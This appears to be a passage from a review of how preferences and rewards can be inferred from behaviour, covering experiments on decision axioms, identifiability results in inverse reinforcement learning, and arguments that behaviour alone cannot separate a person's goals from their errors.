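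As Bayle and colleagues note, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people kept violating independence after reading arguments for it, and larger recent experiments found the same. But failing to correct a violation doesn't prove it was deliberate. People corrected only 29% of their dominance violations, in which they chose a gamble with worse chances throughout, and hardly anyone would knowingly prefer such a gamble. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated rules, even when shown the rule.

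Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans on irrelevant alternatives, one of the two axioms that had held up. People who had selected the axiom and then violated it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for people who had selected and violated its opposite. This confirms the earlier result, but the effect was less than half as large. 78% of participants selected the axiom and 51% selected its opposite, so at least 29% selected two rules that contradict each other. Many online participants evidently selected rules without a considered commitment to them.

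### Including people who reject the axioms

Nielsen and Rehbeck invited people to revise their choices only if they had selected a rule and then violated it. Herweg and colleagues object that this leaves out the people most likely to violate an axiom on purpose. They also suspect that the absurd opposite rules made the axioms look more attractive. In their own experiment, they dropped the opposite rules and let all participants reconsider all their choices, showing the choices relevant to each axiom together.

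Herweg and colleagues count a violation as a mistake if the person ends up endorsing the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if she ends up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. The table gives results for the 237 students who saw which prizes went with which numbers. "Consistency" means treating two gambles alike if they give the same chances of the same prizes. The last two columns show intentional violations as a share of all the violations they could classify.

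| Axiom | Initially endorsed it | Violated it at least once | Intentional, all students | Intentional, initial endorsers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 83% | 52% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 28% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 54% | 40% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 40% | 91% | 63% |

Whether most violations look intentional thus depends partly on whether the analyst counts people who never endorsed the axiom. The definitions also make violations more likely to be classed as intentional. A student was counted as making a mistake only if she changed her lottery choices, but she could be counted as violating an axiom intentionally if she turned it down at the start and then changed nothing. She may have turned it down because she preferred to make her own choices, not because she disagreed with it. However, in about 29% of the intentional cases, students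 had changed their minds about the axiom during the experiment, which is hard to explain by fatigue.

Of the 237 students, 26 never violated any of the four axioms, 26 violated them only by mistake, and 55 violated them only intentionally. The other 130 fit none of these groups.

### Whether reconsidered choices are more stable

If people have settled preferences but make mistakes in acting on them, reconsidering should bring their choices closer to those preferences each time. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tested this with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The researchers presented the same investments in several ways, such as a two-stage gamble or a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. They then pointed out conflicting answers and asked the students whether it made sense for those answers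 to differ. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the procedure.

Among these 237, the share of possible inconsistencies between displays fell from 22.4% at the start to 8.4% at the end. For the axiom that two-stage and single-stage gambles are equivalent, it fell from 26.1% to 8.9%. Being asked to reconsider was not enough to make students change their answers, since they changed 46% of inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of consistent ones.

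The inconsistency rate did not fall for one axiom, going from 13.9% to 14.2%. This axiom requires people to make the same later investment whether or not they have first turned down a safe one. Benjamin and colleagues think some of these violations may reflect real preferences.

Intransitivity fell even further, from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%. But the researchers resolved cycles by inviting students to rank the options, and any ranking is transitive. Students could decline to rank, so the fall shows that most were willing to give a ranking, but it doesn't show that they had one beforehand.

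Comparing the two sessions is a better test, because students could remove their inconsistencies each time without settling on the same preferences. Their first answers in the two sessions agreed 68.1% of the time, and their final answers 72.2%. For students who faced the same sums in both sessions, agreement was 72.5% for first answers and 77.7% for final answers. Reconsidering made choices more stable, but only slightly, given how many inconsistencies it removed.

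### First choices or revised choices

To predict how people will buy insurance or lottery tickets, an analyst needs their first choices, because nobody will point out conflicts when they buy. Violations are part of the behaviour to predict, even if people would regret them. The analyst can still fit expected utility to these choices, but the estimated utilities depend on which questions were asked. If someone takes the certain $10 and then the 20% chance of $13.50, the first choice implies a utility for $10 above 0.8 and the second implies one below 0.8.

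An adviser who wants to help a client get what she would want on reflection has more reason to use revised choices. But the client has to make the revisions herself, because independence shows only that her two choices conflict, not which one was the mistake. If the first was, the utility of $10 is below 0.8, and if the second was, it is above 0.8. More generally, behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from her errors.

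The adviser also cannot test the theory by checking whether the revised choices are transitive. If a computer made them transitive, or the client did so because someone asked her for a ranking, their transitivity is no evidence that she had a stable ranking to begin with. The adviser can then use a theorem to recover the preferences behind the revised choices, but not to show that those preferences are any truer than her original ones. It would help to ask her again some weeks later, and to check whether she revises differently when the options are presented in another form.

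The case for using revised choices is strongest for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, because people revise their choices to satisfy these axioms much more readily than to satisfy the opposite ones. These axioms support a ranking of the options. Measuring how much better one option is than another also requires the independence axiom, and people are much less willing to revise their choices to satisfy it. An adviser could therefore have good grounds for trusting a client's ranking and still not know what risks she would want to take to get her first choice instead of her second.

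## Inferring rewards from behaviour over time

People often choose an action because of what it leads to. A student may revise on a Friday night without enjoying it, because she wants to pass an exam. An analyst who looked only at that evening might conclude that she likes revising. To avoid this mistake, he has to separate the appeal of the action from the appeal of its consequences.

### Markov decision processes

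The standard model for such choices is the Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states, meaning the situations a person can be in
- a set of actions she can take in each state
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s
- a discount factor β between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts β^t times as much as one now

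"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

Suppose a walker reaches a junction where the left path leads to a beach and the right path to a car park. The walk ends at either place. She gets a reward of 2 at the beach and 0 at the car park, and she doesn't care which path she walks along. The long-run value of an action, Q(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

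Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (the expected value of V(s′))

Here V(s′) is the value of the next state. If we ignore discounting on such a short walk, the left path has a long-run value of 2 and the right path 0.

### Two fields with one model

Economists call the problem of inferring rewards from such behaviour dynamic discrete choice. In a well-known early application, John Rust modelled decisions about when to replace bus engines. Computer scientists call the same problem inverse reinforcement learning, a field that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. It is the inverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy that maximises a given reward function.

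To explain noisy choices, economists assume that every action comes with a random extra payoff, which the person can see and the analyst cannot. Many computer scientists instead assume that the person gets a bonus for keeping her choices varied, measured by their entropy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models give identical choice probabilities if the noise and the bonus have matching scales, so no record of states and actions could distinguish them.

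Economists usually give the random payoffs the double exponential distribution that Yellott linked to Luce's axiom, and assume that they are independent across actions and over time. The person takes the action with the highest sum of Q and random payoff. Her choices then follow Luce's formula, with long-run values in place of scores:

π(a | s) = e^Q(s, a) / (the sum of e^Q(s, b) over every action b)

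This is the softmax rule, and with two actions it is the Bradley–Terry model. The value of a state, averaged over the random payoffs, is V(s) = ln(the sum of e^Q(s, b)). Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives

ln π(a | s) − ln π(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

The walker takes the left path 88% of the time, so the log-odds are 2 and the left path's long-run value is 2 higher than the right's. Her choices at the junction reveal only this difference, so they don't show whether she enjoys the left path or wants to reach the beach.

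### Potential shaping

Even an analyst who knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor has too little data to determine the rewards. With S states and A actions in each, there are S × A rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so only S × (A − 1) of them are independent, which is one too few for each state.

Potential shaping describes exactly what this leaves open. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and change the reward to

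r(s, a) + β × (the expected value of Φ(s′)) − Φ(s)

The person now gets a bonus of Φ(s′) for entering a state and loses the same amount when she leaves. Over a long run of choices, the bonuses and losses cancel except for the Φ of her starting state, which she cannot affect, so her choices stay the same. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that this is the only ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch gave the corresponding result for the entropy model in 2021.

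A second ambiguity appears if rewards can also depend on which state comes next. Suppose an outing has an even chance of sun or rain. Adding 10 to its reward in the sun and subtracting 10 in the rain leaves its expected reward unchanged, so the person chooses it just as often. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call this S′-redistribution, a term that also covers any change to the reward for a transition that never happens. They prove that softmax behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and that all rewards consistent with that behaviour rank every policy in the same order, as long as the environment stays the same.

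Perfect behaviour reveals less, because an analyst who saw the walker always take the left path would learn that it was better, but not whether by 2 or by 200. Ng and Russell described the set of rewards that fit optimal behaviour when rewards depend only on the state. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Skalse and Abate show that even a policy that reveals every optimal action doesn't generally determine how the other policies rank. Mistakes supply the missing information only if people make them at the rates that the softmax rule predicts.

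### A perfect fit with the wrong reward

Rawat and Rust give a simple recipe for a reward that always fits. The analyst sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. At the beach and the car park, the walker's only option is to end the walk, so that action has probability 1 and reward 0.

| | True reward | Logarithm of the observed probability |
|---|---|---|
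| Taking the left path | 0 | −0.13 |
| Taking the right path | 0 | −2.13 |
| Ending at the beach | 2 | 0 |
| Ending at the car park | 0 | 0 |

Both columns predict that she will go left 88% of the time. They differ by potential shaping, with Φ equal to the true value of each state. But the second column describes someone who dislikes the right path and doesn't care where she ends up.

Suppose the council reroutes the paths so that the left one leads to the car park and the right one to the beach. The real walker will go right 88% of the time, but the second column predicts that she will still go left 88% of the time.

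This is consistent with a theorem that Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999, under which potential shaping preserves optimal behaviour whatever the transition probabilities are. Their theorem attaches each bonus to the state a person actually reaches, whereas the second column attaches the beach's value to the left path, because that path used to lead there. In the original environment, the walker reached the beach whenever she took the left path, so her behaviour could not show whether the value belonged to the path or the beach.

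*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the recipe works for any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen, even if the person doesn't follow the softmax rule. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a reward is the true one. Rawat and Rust report that Brian Ziebart and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had held back. This is good evidence that the model can predict routes in Pittsburgh under the same conditions, but it might have predicted them equally well with a reward that mixed up liking a road and wanting to get where it leads.

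### Assuming that one reward is known

Economists usually assume that the analyst already knows the reward for one action in every state, which supplies the missing number for each state.

Suppose a bus manager can keep or replace an engine that is either new or worn. The analyst knows that replacing it costs 5, in units of the noise, and always provides a new engine. The discount factor is 0.9. The manager replaces new engines 5% of the time and worn engines 50% of the time.

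Under the softmax rule, the value of a state equals the long-run value of replacing minus the logarithm of the probability of replacing. Replacing has the same cost and result in both states, so its long-run value is the same too. A new engine is therefore worth ln(0.50 / 0.05), or about 2.3, more than a worn one. The manager replaces worn engines exactly half the time, so keeping and replacing them must have equal long-run values. If a worn engine stays worn, the immediate reward for keeping it is −5 + 0.9 × 2.3, or about −2.9. Kang proves that the same reasoning works in general, because the known rewards give one linear equation per state and these equations have exactly one solution.

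The accuracy of the answer depends on the rewards the analyst treats as known. If he assumed that the right path, the beach and the car park all had a reward of 0, he would infer a reward of 2 for the left path. He would fit the walker's behaviour perfectly but mispredict it after the rerouting. Kang calls the assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't rule out any preferences over state–action pairs. That term is reasonable if the analyst only wants to describe behaviour in the current environment. If he wants to predict behaviour in a new one, the assumption is a factual claim that he cannot test with the old data.

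Sometimes the claim is plausible. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction readers by Lee and colleagues, which assumes that a reader who quits gets zero reward from then on. Even this assumption could fail if the reader has better alternatives on some evenings than on others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that knowing an average reward in each state is also enough. For example, medical records might show the average outcome of standard care for each kind of patient. An analyst could use these averages to infer doctors' goals, but only if the recorded outcome is what the doctors care about.

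Another approach restricts what the reward can depend on. If the walker's reward depends only on where she is, both paths must have the same reward at the junction, and the whole difference of 2 must come from the destinations. Justin Fu and colleagues used this idea in their 2018 method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust recount that Fu's team disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. An ant trained by an imitation method then failed completely, but one trained on the inferred reward developed a new way of crawling. The proof behind the method requires that an action taken in a given state always has the same result and that the reward depends only on the state. The method would give the wrong answer for a walker who takes the left path for its view.

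### Observing people in several environments

An analyst can avoid assuming any reward in advance by observing the same person in different environments. Before the rerouting, the left path and the beach together were worth 2 more than the right path and the car park. Afterwards, the right path and the beach together were worth 2 more than the left path and the car park. Both can be true only if the paths are equally good and the beach is worth 2 more than the car park.

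Even so, the analyst could subtract 1 from the reward for both paths and add 1 at both destinations without changing the walker's choices in either environment. To find out how much she enjoys walking, he would need a different kind of change, such as a path that sometimes leads straight home. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to an added constant if their transition probabilities differ enough. They assume that rewards depend only on the current state and action, and that the person pursues the same rewards in both environments.

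Without a second environment, there is no worst-case guarantee. Skalse and Abate prove that whatever behaviour the analyst has observed, some pair of rewards that fit it can disagree as much as possible about how to rank policies once the transition probabilities change even slightly (a distance of 1 on their scale from 0 to 1). The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided that actions affect what happens next.

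The outing with an even chance of sun or rain shows how a tiny change in the odds can matter so much. Adding 1,000 to the reward in the sun and subtracting 1,000 in the rain doesn't change the outing's expected value while the chances are equal. If the chance of sun rises to 51%, the same adjustment makes the outing worth 20 more, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about. Larger adjustments have larger effects, and the old data don't limit their size.

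These theorems concern the worst reward that fits the observed behaviour, and an analyst might never choose one so extreme. If he preferred small rewards or ruled out implausible ones, his predictions might be accurate for small changes, but that accuracy would depend on those extra assumptions. The theorems don't conflict with the result of Cao and colleagues, because that result uses behaviour from two environments.

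Collecting such behaviour can be expensive. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers a robotics lab that can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. The paper's method first tries every available environment, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter for transfer. In the experiments, it learned an equally transferable reward with as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that the alternatives needed. The main guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the expert follows the softmax policy for it with a known amount of noise.

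Economists can rarely choose environments this way. Danish car buyers faced nearly the same tax for years, and if the government did change it, their tastes might change over the same period. The buyers would then have a different reward in each environment, so an analyst could not combine the two to infer a single reward.

### Discounting and changes of mind

All these results assume that people discount exponentially, so that each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. This is the only kind of discounting under which plans never change merely because time passes. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

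*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the plan to join, exercise and enjoy the benefits is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to going home. But once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

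What she does depends on how she handles this conflict. A resolute person sticks to her original plan and exercises. A naive one joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated one doesn't join, because she foresees that she would go home. An analyst who saw only the sophisticated person's choice might conclude that she didn't want to be fit.

Knowing exactly how someone discounts does not solve the problem. Compare the naive person above with a second naive person, who has the same discount function but different rewards:

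| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |

For both people, joining seems worth 1 more than going home, and exercising later seems worth 1 less than going home. They will make the same choices with the same probabilities, even though the second person just likes having a membership. Suppose an adviser wants to know what each person would do if they discounted exponentially, with a factor of 0.9. At the gym, exercising would be worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 to the first person, who should stay, but still −1 to the second, who should go home. The adviser couldn't tell from their behaviour which advice to give each of them.

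Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for every reward function, in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, if the person's discount weight for a one-step delay differs from the adviser's. It affects resolute and sophisticated people as well as naive ones.

Experiments suggest that the problem applies to real people. Skalse and Abate cite research going back to 1981 which suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than exponential discounting. In experiments, people sometimes reverse their preference between two delayed rewards, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. Exponential discounting cannot explain a reversal caused only by the passage of time, because waiting changes the value of both rewards by the same proportion. Outside the laboratory, reversals are harder to interpret. Someone who joins a gym and doesn't go may discount hyperbolically,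 or she may be more tired than she expected. Skalse and Abate leave open whether the resolute, naive or sophisticated model fits people best.

### Mistaken beliefs

People act on what they think will happen, so the analyst also needs to know their beliefs. Economists usually assume rational expectations, under which a person's beliefs match the true transition probabilities. The analyst can then estimate those beliefs from what actually happens.

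This assumption gives the wrong result if the walker takes the left path because she mistakenly believes it leads to the beach. An analyst who knows that the path leads to the car park, and who correctly assumes that she likes both paths equally, will conclude that she prefers the car park.

Analysts can sometimes infer beliefs instead, if they know the reward. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who can be assumed to want to win. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, the researchers could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. Most people's goals are less obvious than a tennis player's, and their choices alone cannot determine both what they want and what they believe.

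The same difficulty arises in Lee and colleagues' study of fiction readers, since a reader's decision to continue depends on what she expects from later episodes. Their method uses the actual sequence of episodes, so the researchers don't have to model her expectations explicitly. But the inferred rewards are correct only if readers' expectations match how the stories tend to develop.

### People who are still learning

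The theorems also treat the policy as fixed, but people often have to discover what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several film genres before finding that she enjoys thrillers most. A recommendation system that treated her early choices as settled preferences would get her tastes wrong.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study two kinds of learner. The first is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An analyst can eventually predict her best option well by guessing that it is whatever she chose last, but he cannot generally learn how much better it is than the others. Suppose thrillers are worth 10 to her and comedies 9. After trying both, she may watch thrillers almost every time, just as she would if comedies were worth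 1. They prove that for any method of estimating the sizes of rewards, there is some no-regret learner for whom the average error never disappears.

The second kind of learner gradually learns the true rewards but continues to choose by the softmax rule. She still watches comedies sometimes, and more often if they are nearly as good as thrillers. An analyst can recover the sizes of the rewards by counting her choices, because her early experiments make up a shrinking share of the data. He has to know how noisy her choices are. He also has to fix the total of the rewards, because adding the same amount to each would not change her choices.

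How long an analyst should watch depends on which of the two learners is choosing. If someone's mistakes fade with practice, her later choices will show more and more clearly which option she likes best, but will reveal little about how much she likes the others. Her early choices are more varied, but they partly reflect what she had not yet learned.

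## Separating a person's goals from their errors

To infer rewards from behaviour, an analyst has to assume how a person turns rewards into actions, for example by the softmax rule. People make so many systematic errors that any simple rule will be partly wrong, so the analyst may want to infer the rule from behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never reveal both the rule and the rewards, even if the analyst favours simple explanations.

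### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann call the rule that turns rewards into actions a planner. It includes all of a person's biases, false beliefs and lapses of memory. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person's behaviour is the output of a planner applied to a reward function.
2. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour.
3. Some planner–reward pairs that misdescribe the person are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
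4. The true pair is not simple enough to stand out from these.

Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. For any behaviour, there is a possible planner that produces it whatever the reward is, so the behaviour is compatible with every reward function. This is true even if the analyst knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation.

Suppose Sam stays up late at home, where he has his phone, but goes to bed on time when he camps without it. His friends think that he wants to go to bed on time in both places and that the phone tempts him to stay up. The table shows their account and four others that predict the same behaviour. Each pair of numbers gives the reward for staying up, then the reward for going to bed.

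| Account | How Sam chooses | Rewards at home | Rewards when camping | What would be best for him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His friends' | Takes the better option, but always stays up if he has his phone | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Bed in both places |
| Perfectly rational | Takes the option with the higher reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | What he already does |
| Indifferent | Stays up at home and goes to bed when camping, whatever the rewards | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | It makes no difference |
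| Perfectly anti-rational | Takes the option with the lower reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | The opposite of what he does |
| His friends', reversed | Takes the worse option, but always stays up if he has his phone | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | Staying up in both places |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the rational, indifferent and anti-rational accounts degenerate, because anyone could construct them mechanically from a list of what Sam does.

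### Why simplicity does not help

When two theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

If a planner and a reward fit Sam's behaviour, a program for the pair becomes a program for his behaviour once we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. So the shortest program for his behaviour is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits. A few more lines turn it into a degenerate pair. For the rational account, those lines define a reward of 1 for whatever action the program predicts and 0 for any other, and a planner that picks the action with the higher reward. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the friends'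 account takes even less code, just a minus sign on the planner and another on the reward.

This supports step 3, but step 4 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair must be complex because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of these people would have to list such effects as errors. The rational account has no errors to list, since it counts everything they do as what they want.

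However, any program for people's behaviour has to reproduce those details too. If people's brains pursue goals by a biased method, the shortest such program might already contain the true planner and reward. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true pair, and always choosing the shortest program would identify the true one.

Even then, the true pair might be only slightly simpler than its rivals. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves the probability for each extra bit of program, so a three-bit advantage would make the true pair only eight times as likely as a rival. More observations of Sam would not improve those odds, because the competing pairs all predict the same behaviour. The odds also depend on the programming language. In a report published by NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer of an earlier draft asked for an upper limit on the extra length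 that the degenerate pairs need. The final paper still relies on an intuitive sense of which languages are reasonable.

### Opposite advice from the same behaviour

Potential shaping is a much less serious problem, because all the rewards it leaves open make the same course of action best in the environment where the analyst observed the person. But the accounts of Sam differ on whether he should go to bed tonight. Watching him in a new environment wouldn't show which account is right, because each can be extended to cover whatever he does there.

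Without further assumptions, someone trying to help Sam therefore has no safe option. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that any policy the helper follows is a bad choice under some reward function. Under that reward function, the helper falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have under any reward function. The helper cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits Sam's behaviour.

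The same argument applies to physics, where a "law" that lists every event would also explain the history of the universe. Nobody thinks this undermines physics, but physicists mostly want predictions, and *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay, points out that theories with identical predictions are interchangeable for that purpose. An analyst who only wanted to predict Sam's bedtime could likewise use any row of the table, but the choice of row matters once someone wants to help him.

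### Other measures of simplicity

Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out all the degenerate pairs. The indifferent account runs as fast as the behaviour program itself, so it remains a candidate. The rational account is slower if it has to check each option against the behaviour program to find the one that earns the reward. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a shortcut for the two pairs other than the indifferent one, in which the planner recognises this kind of reward and reads the action off directly.

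Another proposal would require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that others would replace them, such as one in which Sam is indifferent in half of all situations and perfectly rational in the rest. The requirement also assumes something about how complex people's goals are relative to their planning, which is a claim about psychology rather than simplicity. It also cannot separate the friends' account from its reverse, because the two differ only by two minus signs.

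### Excluding absurd planners

Hardly anyone would believe the anti-rational account, in which Sam always does what is worst for him. An analyst can rule it out by assuming that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. But this assumption also favours the perfectly rational account over the friends' account, because a perfectly rational Sam never makes a mistake.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An analyst who assumed near-perfect planning might conclude that she wanted to miss it. To avoid this conclusion, the analyst has to allow for planning errors and also restrict what people can want. In Sam's case, the analyst could assume that sleep is worth the same at home as at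 a campsite. The difference in Sam's behaviour would then have to be attributed to the phone, but only because the analyst had assumed that Sam's wants were the same in both places.

Even if we knew that Sam was perfectly rational, some questions about his welfare would remain open. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, point out that people may care about which options they have, as well as which one they take. Sam might be happiest if someone else locked his phone away, but never lock it away himself because he would be admitting he is weak. He would then behave exactly like someone who is happy to have the phone. Economists usually assume that people care only about what they end up with, and choices cannot test this assumption.

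### Speech, physiology and agreement between people

If Sam says he wishes he went to bed earlier, his statement is also behaviour, so every account in the table can be extended to cover it. If he is anti-rational, his words may be as misleading as his actions. To use his statement as evidence, the analyst must assume that he is sincere and knows what he wants. Inviting people to revise their choices, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, likewise helps only if they judge better the second time.

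Looking inside the brain could provide evidence that behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand that Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards. She calls his bet. She may want to win the money and have calculated that Bob probably lacks those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confident play that he has them. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but either would lead her to call.

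A record of Alice's thinking could show whether she was calculating odds or reading Bob's manner. But to use it, a researcher would need to know which brain activity represents the odds and which represents Bob's confidence. Kőszegi and Rabin make the same point about smiles, brain scans and happiness surveys, which all need an assumption to connect them to well-being.

People also tend to agree about when someone is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An AI developer could ask many people for such judgements and train a system to imitate them. This approach would assume that the shared judgements are correct, or at least good enough to act on. The judgements are not universal, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and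 Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

### Revealing errors through obvious preferences

When one preference is obvious, an analyst can use it to find a person's errors, then use the errors to infer preferences that are less obvious. Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate this with a fair coin. After seeing three heads in a row, a woman turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. She takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails, although it is worth less on average. Before seeing any flips, she preferred the first bet. She seems to believe that tails is "due", a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

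Suppose that after another three heads, she chooses between two bets. The first gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. The second gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She chooses the first, giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails, which she thinks is more likely, so she must like oranges more than apples. An analyst who ignored her mistake would have found this choice hard to interpret.

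The inference depends on assuming that money is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands. Without that assumption, she might simply enjoy betting against streaks. In their 2008 chapter *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin call such preferences "wacky", which is a fair description when the bets are on coins. An equally safe assumption is harder to find for Sam, because people differ in how much they enjoy staying up.

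### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn people's biases without researchers specifying them. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around a grid with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some planned perfectly, while others had flaws such as looking only a few steps ahead or underestimating the risk of slipping. The network learned to imitate how each kind of person planned, and the researchers then searched for the rewards that best explained the behaviour.

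The score for each inferred reward is how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing it. The table compares five approaches, all using the same type of network. The last column shows how often each approach predicted the moves of the simulated person who planned perfectly, on new grids with rearranged walls.

| What the researchers assumed | Share of maximum reward, average of all 12 | Moves predicted correctly, perfect planner |
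|---|---|---|
| Everyone plans perfectly | 67% | 61% |
| Everyone follows the softmax rule | 80% | 60% |
| The true rewards are known for 7,000 of 8,000 examples | 90% | 62% |
| People plan almost perfectly, so the network starts from perfect planning and adjusts | 86% | 64% |
| Neither known rewards nor near-perfect planning | 3% | 72% |

The approach with the fewest assumptions predicted behaviour best but recovered almost none of the reward, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Adding either known rewards or the assumption that people plan near-perfectly made the inferred rewards useful.

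The network's imprecise planning lowered its score. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed the person planned almost perfectly, the score for the person who really did plan perfectly rose to 98%, but the score for a person who followed the softmax rule was only 9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that researchers would need a middle ground between specifying biases and learning them entirely from data.

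Later work has largely overcome the technical problem. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. It scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' test. In simulated robotics tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, however poor they were. Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the method's estimates approach the best possible ones.

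Their method needs many examples of behaviour with known rewards, and these must show the same kind of behaviour that the method will later be used on. Researchers can get such examples by giving people a goal, such as moving a block into a box. To apply the results to goals that people choose for themselves, they would have to assume that people make the same errors in both cases. Shah and colleagues considered a similar assumption very strong, because people may use different shortcuts for different tasks.

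Some researchers specify the form of the bias in advance and estimate only its strength. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does this for people who plan while attending to only part of a situation. It estimates the attentional biases that make their actions most probable, and gives preliminary answers about when behaviour identifies those biases.

A bias can even make rewards easier to infer if the analyst knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so her choice doesn't reveal which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. But an analyst who doesn't know she is an optimist might conclude that she doesn't mind falling in.

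### Testing for bias by intervening

An AI system that interacts with people can also change what happens to them and see how they respond. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a simulated person who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail. The system sees her choices but not the results.

Suppose she perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ will then seem to her to succeed with probability

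uμ + v(1 − μ)

Biechy and colleagues prove that when a person sometimes misperceives whether an option succeeded, her choices have exactly the same distribution as those of an unbiased person whose options actually succeed at the rates she perceives, provided that both start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way. For example, if she notices only half of her successes and never mistakes a failure for a success, options with success rates of 80% and 60% will seem to her to have rates of 40% and 30%.

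This mistake doesn't change which option looks better. But if u is 0.2 and v is 0.8, the same options will seem to succeed 32% and 44% of the time, and she will learn to favour the worse one. To infer the better option from her choices, the system has to assume that real successes are more likely than failures to seem like successes. This is a mild version of the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

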